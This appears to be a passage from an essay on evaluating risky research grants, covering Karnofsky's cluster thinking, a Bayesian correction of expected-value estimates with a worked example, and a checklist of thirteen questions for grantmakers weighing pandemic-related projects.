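GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky makes the best objection in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He warns that when people multiply a chain of guesses, one large and uncertain number can outweigh everything else they know, and a missing step can ruin the answer without anyone noticing. He prefers to look at a decision from several angles, including expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and to limit the weight given to any shaky argument, however high the stakes it implies.

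An earlier post, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), contains a mathematical version. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is far better than most. A rough estimate of a grant's value needs the same correction. If similar grants have an average value *m* with a standard deviation *s*, and the new estimate *x* has a typical error *e*, then

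adjusted value = (*x*/*e*² + *m*/*s*²) / (1/*e*² + 1/*s*²)

Suppose that past grants like A lost $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and that the estimate for A could easily be wrong by $400,000. Averaging the estimate with the past record, and giving the record more weight because it is less uncertain, turns A's estimated gain of $40,000 into an expected loss of $32,000, although nobody has found a mistake in the original calculation.

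This is a serious problem for A, whose surplus is tiny compared with the uncertainty. It is a weaker reason to ignore B's fourth adviser, because the formula assumes that the values of past grants follow a bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes almost impossible. Pandemics are rare, but the one in 1918 killed tens of millions, so a funder can't dismiss a warning about another as an obvious exaggeration.

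The reply to Karnofsky is that a funder who refuses to write down a number still acts on an implicit estimate. Anyone who accepts these figures for B's benefit and funds it without conditions is behaving as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 20,000. Farquhar and colleagues argue for stating even very uncertain risk estimates, because people can then see where they disagree and are less likely to misjudge small probabilities. They are less hopeful about estimating benefits, since researchers often can't even list what a project might discover.

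Karnofsky accepts much of this. He thinks such sums are valuable for generating ideas and discussion, and says that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more to expose disagreements and raise new questions than to rank charities. Farber worries that a simple test will make officials too confident. A funder can meet both concerns by using the sum to find the figures that matter most, then making the final choice on wider grounds. If B comes out ahead in the sum but every experienced virologist opposes it, the funder should find out why before funding it.

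### Questions to answer in writing

Before approving a grant like A or B, a grantmaker should write down answers to the questions below. Several are adapted from BlueDot's advice and from earlier US criteria for risky pathogen research, described in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

1. What will the applicants do if the answer is no, and who else is likely to produce the same result?
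2. How likely is the project to succeed, who will use the result, and have they said so?
3. How many people will the grant add to the field, and how many would the same money add through training?
4. If those people spend their careers on similar projects, will they do more good than harm?
5. If everything the team produced became public, who would benefit?
6. What chance of serious harm would make the grant a mistake, and what evidence puts the true chance below it?
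7. Which competent adviser is most worried, and why?
8. Could a safer project, or a safer version of this one, achieve most of the same benefit?
9. Whom might the grant draw towards harmful work, and whom might it draw away?
10. Can the team and its institution respond quickly to an accident or a dangerous discovery, and who will decide what they publish?
11. Which other funders have considered the project, and what did they conclude?
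12. What could a small first payment reveal, and which result would end the project?
13. What should have happened after one, three and five years if these answers are right?
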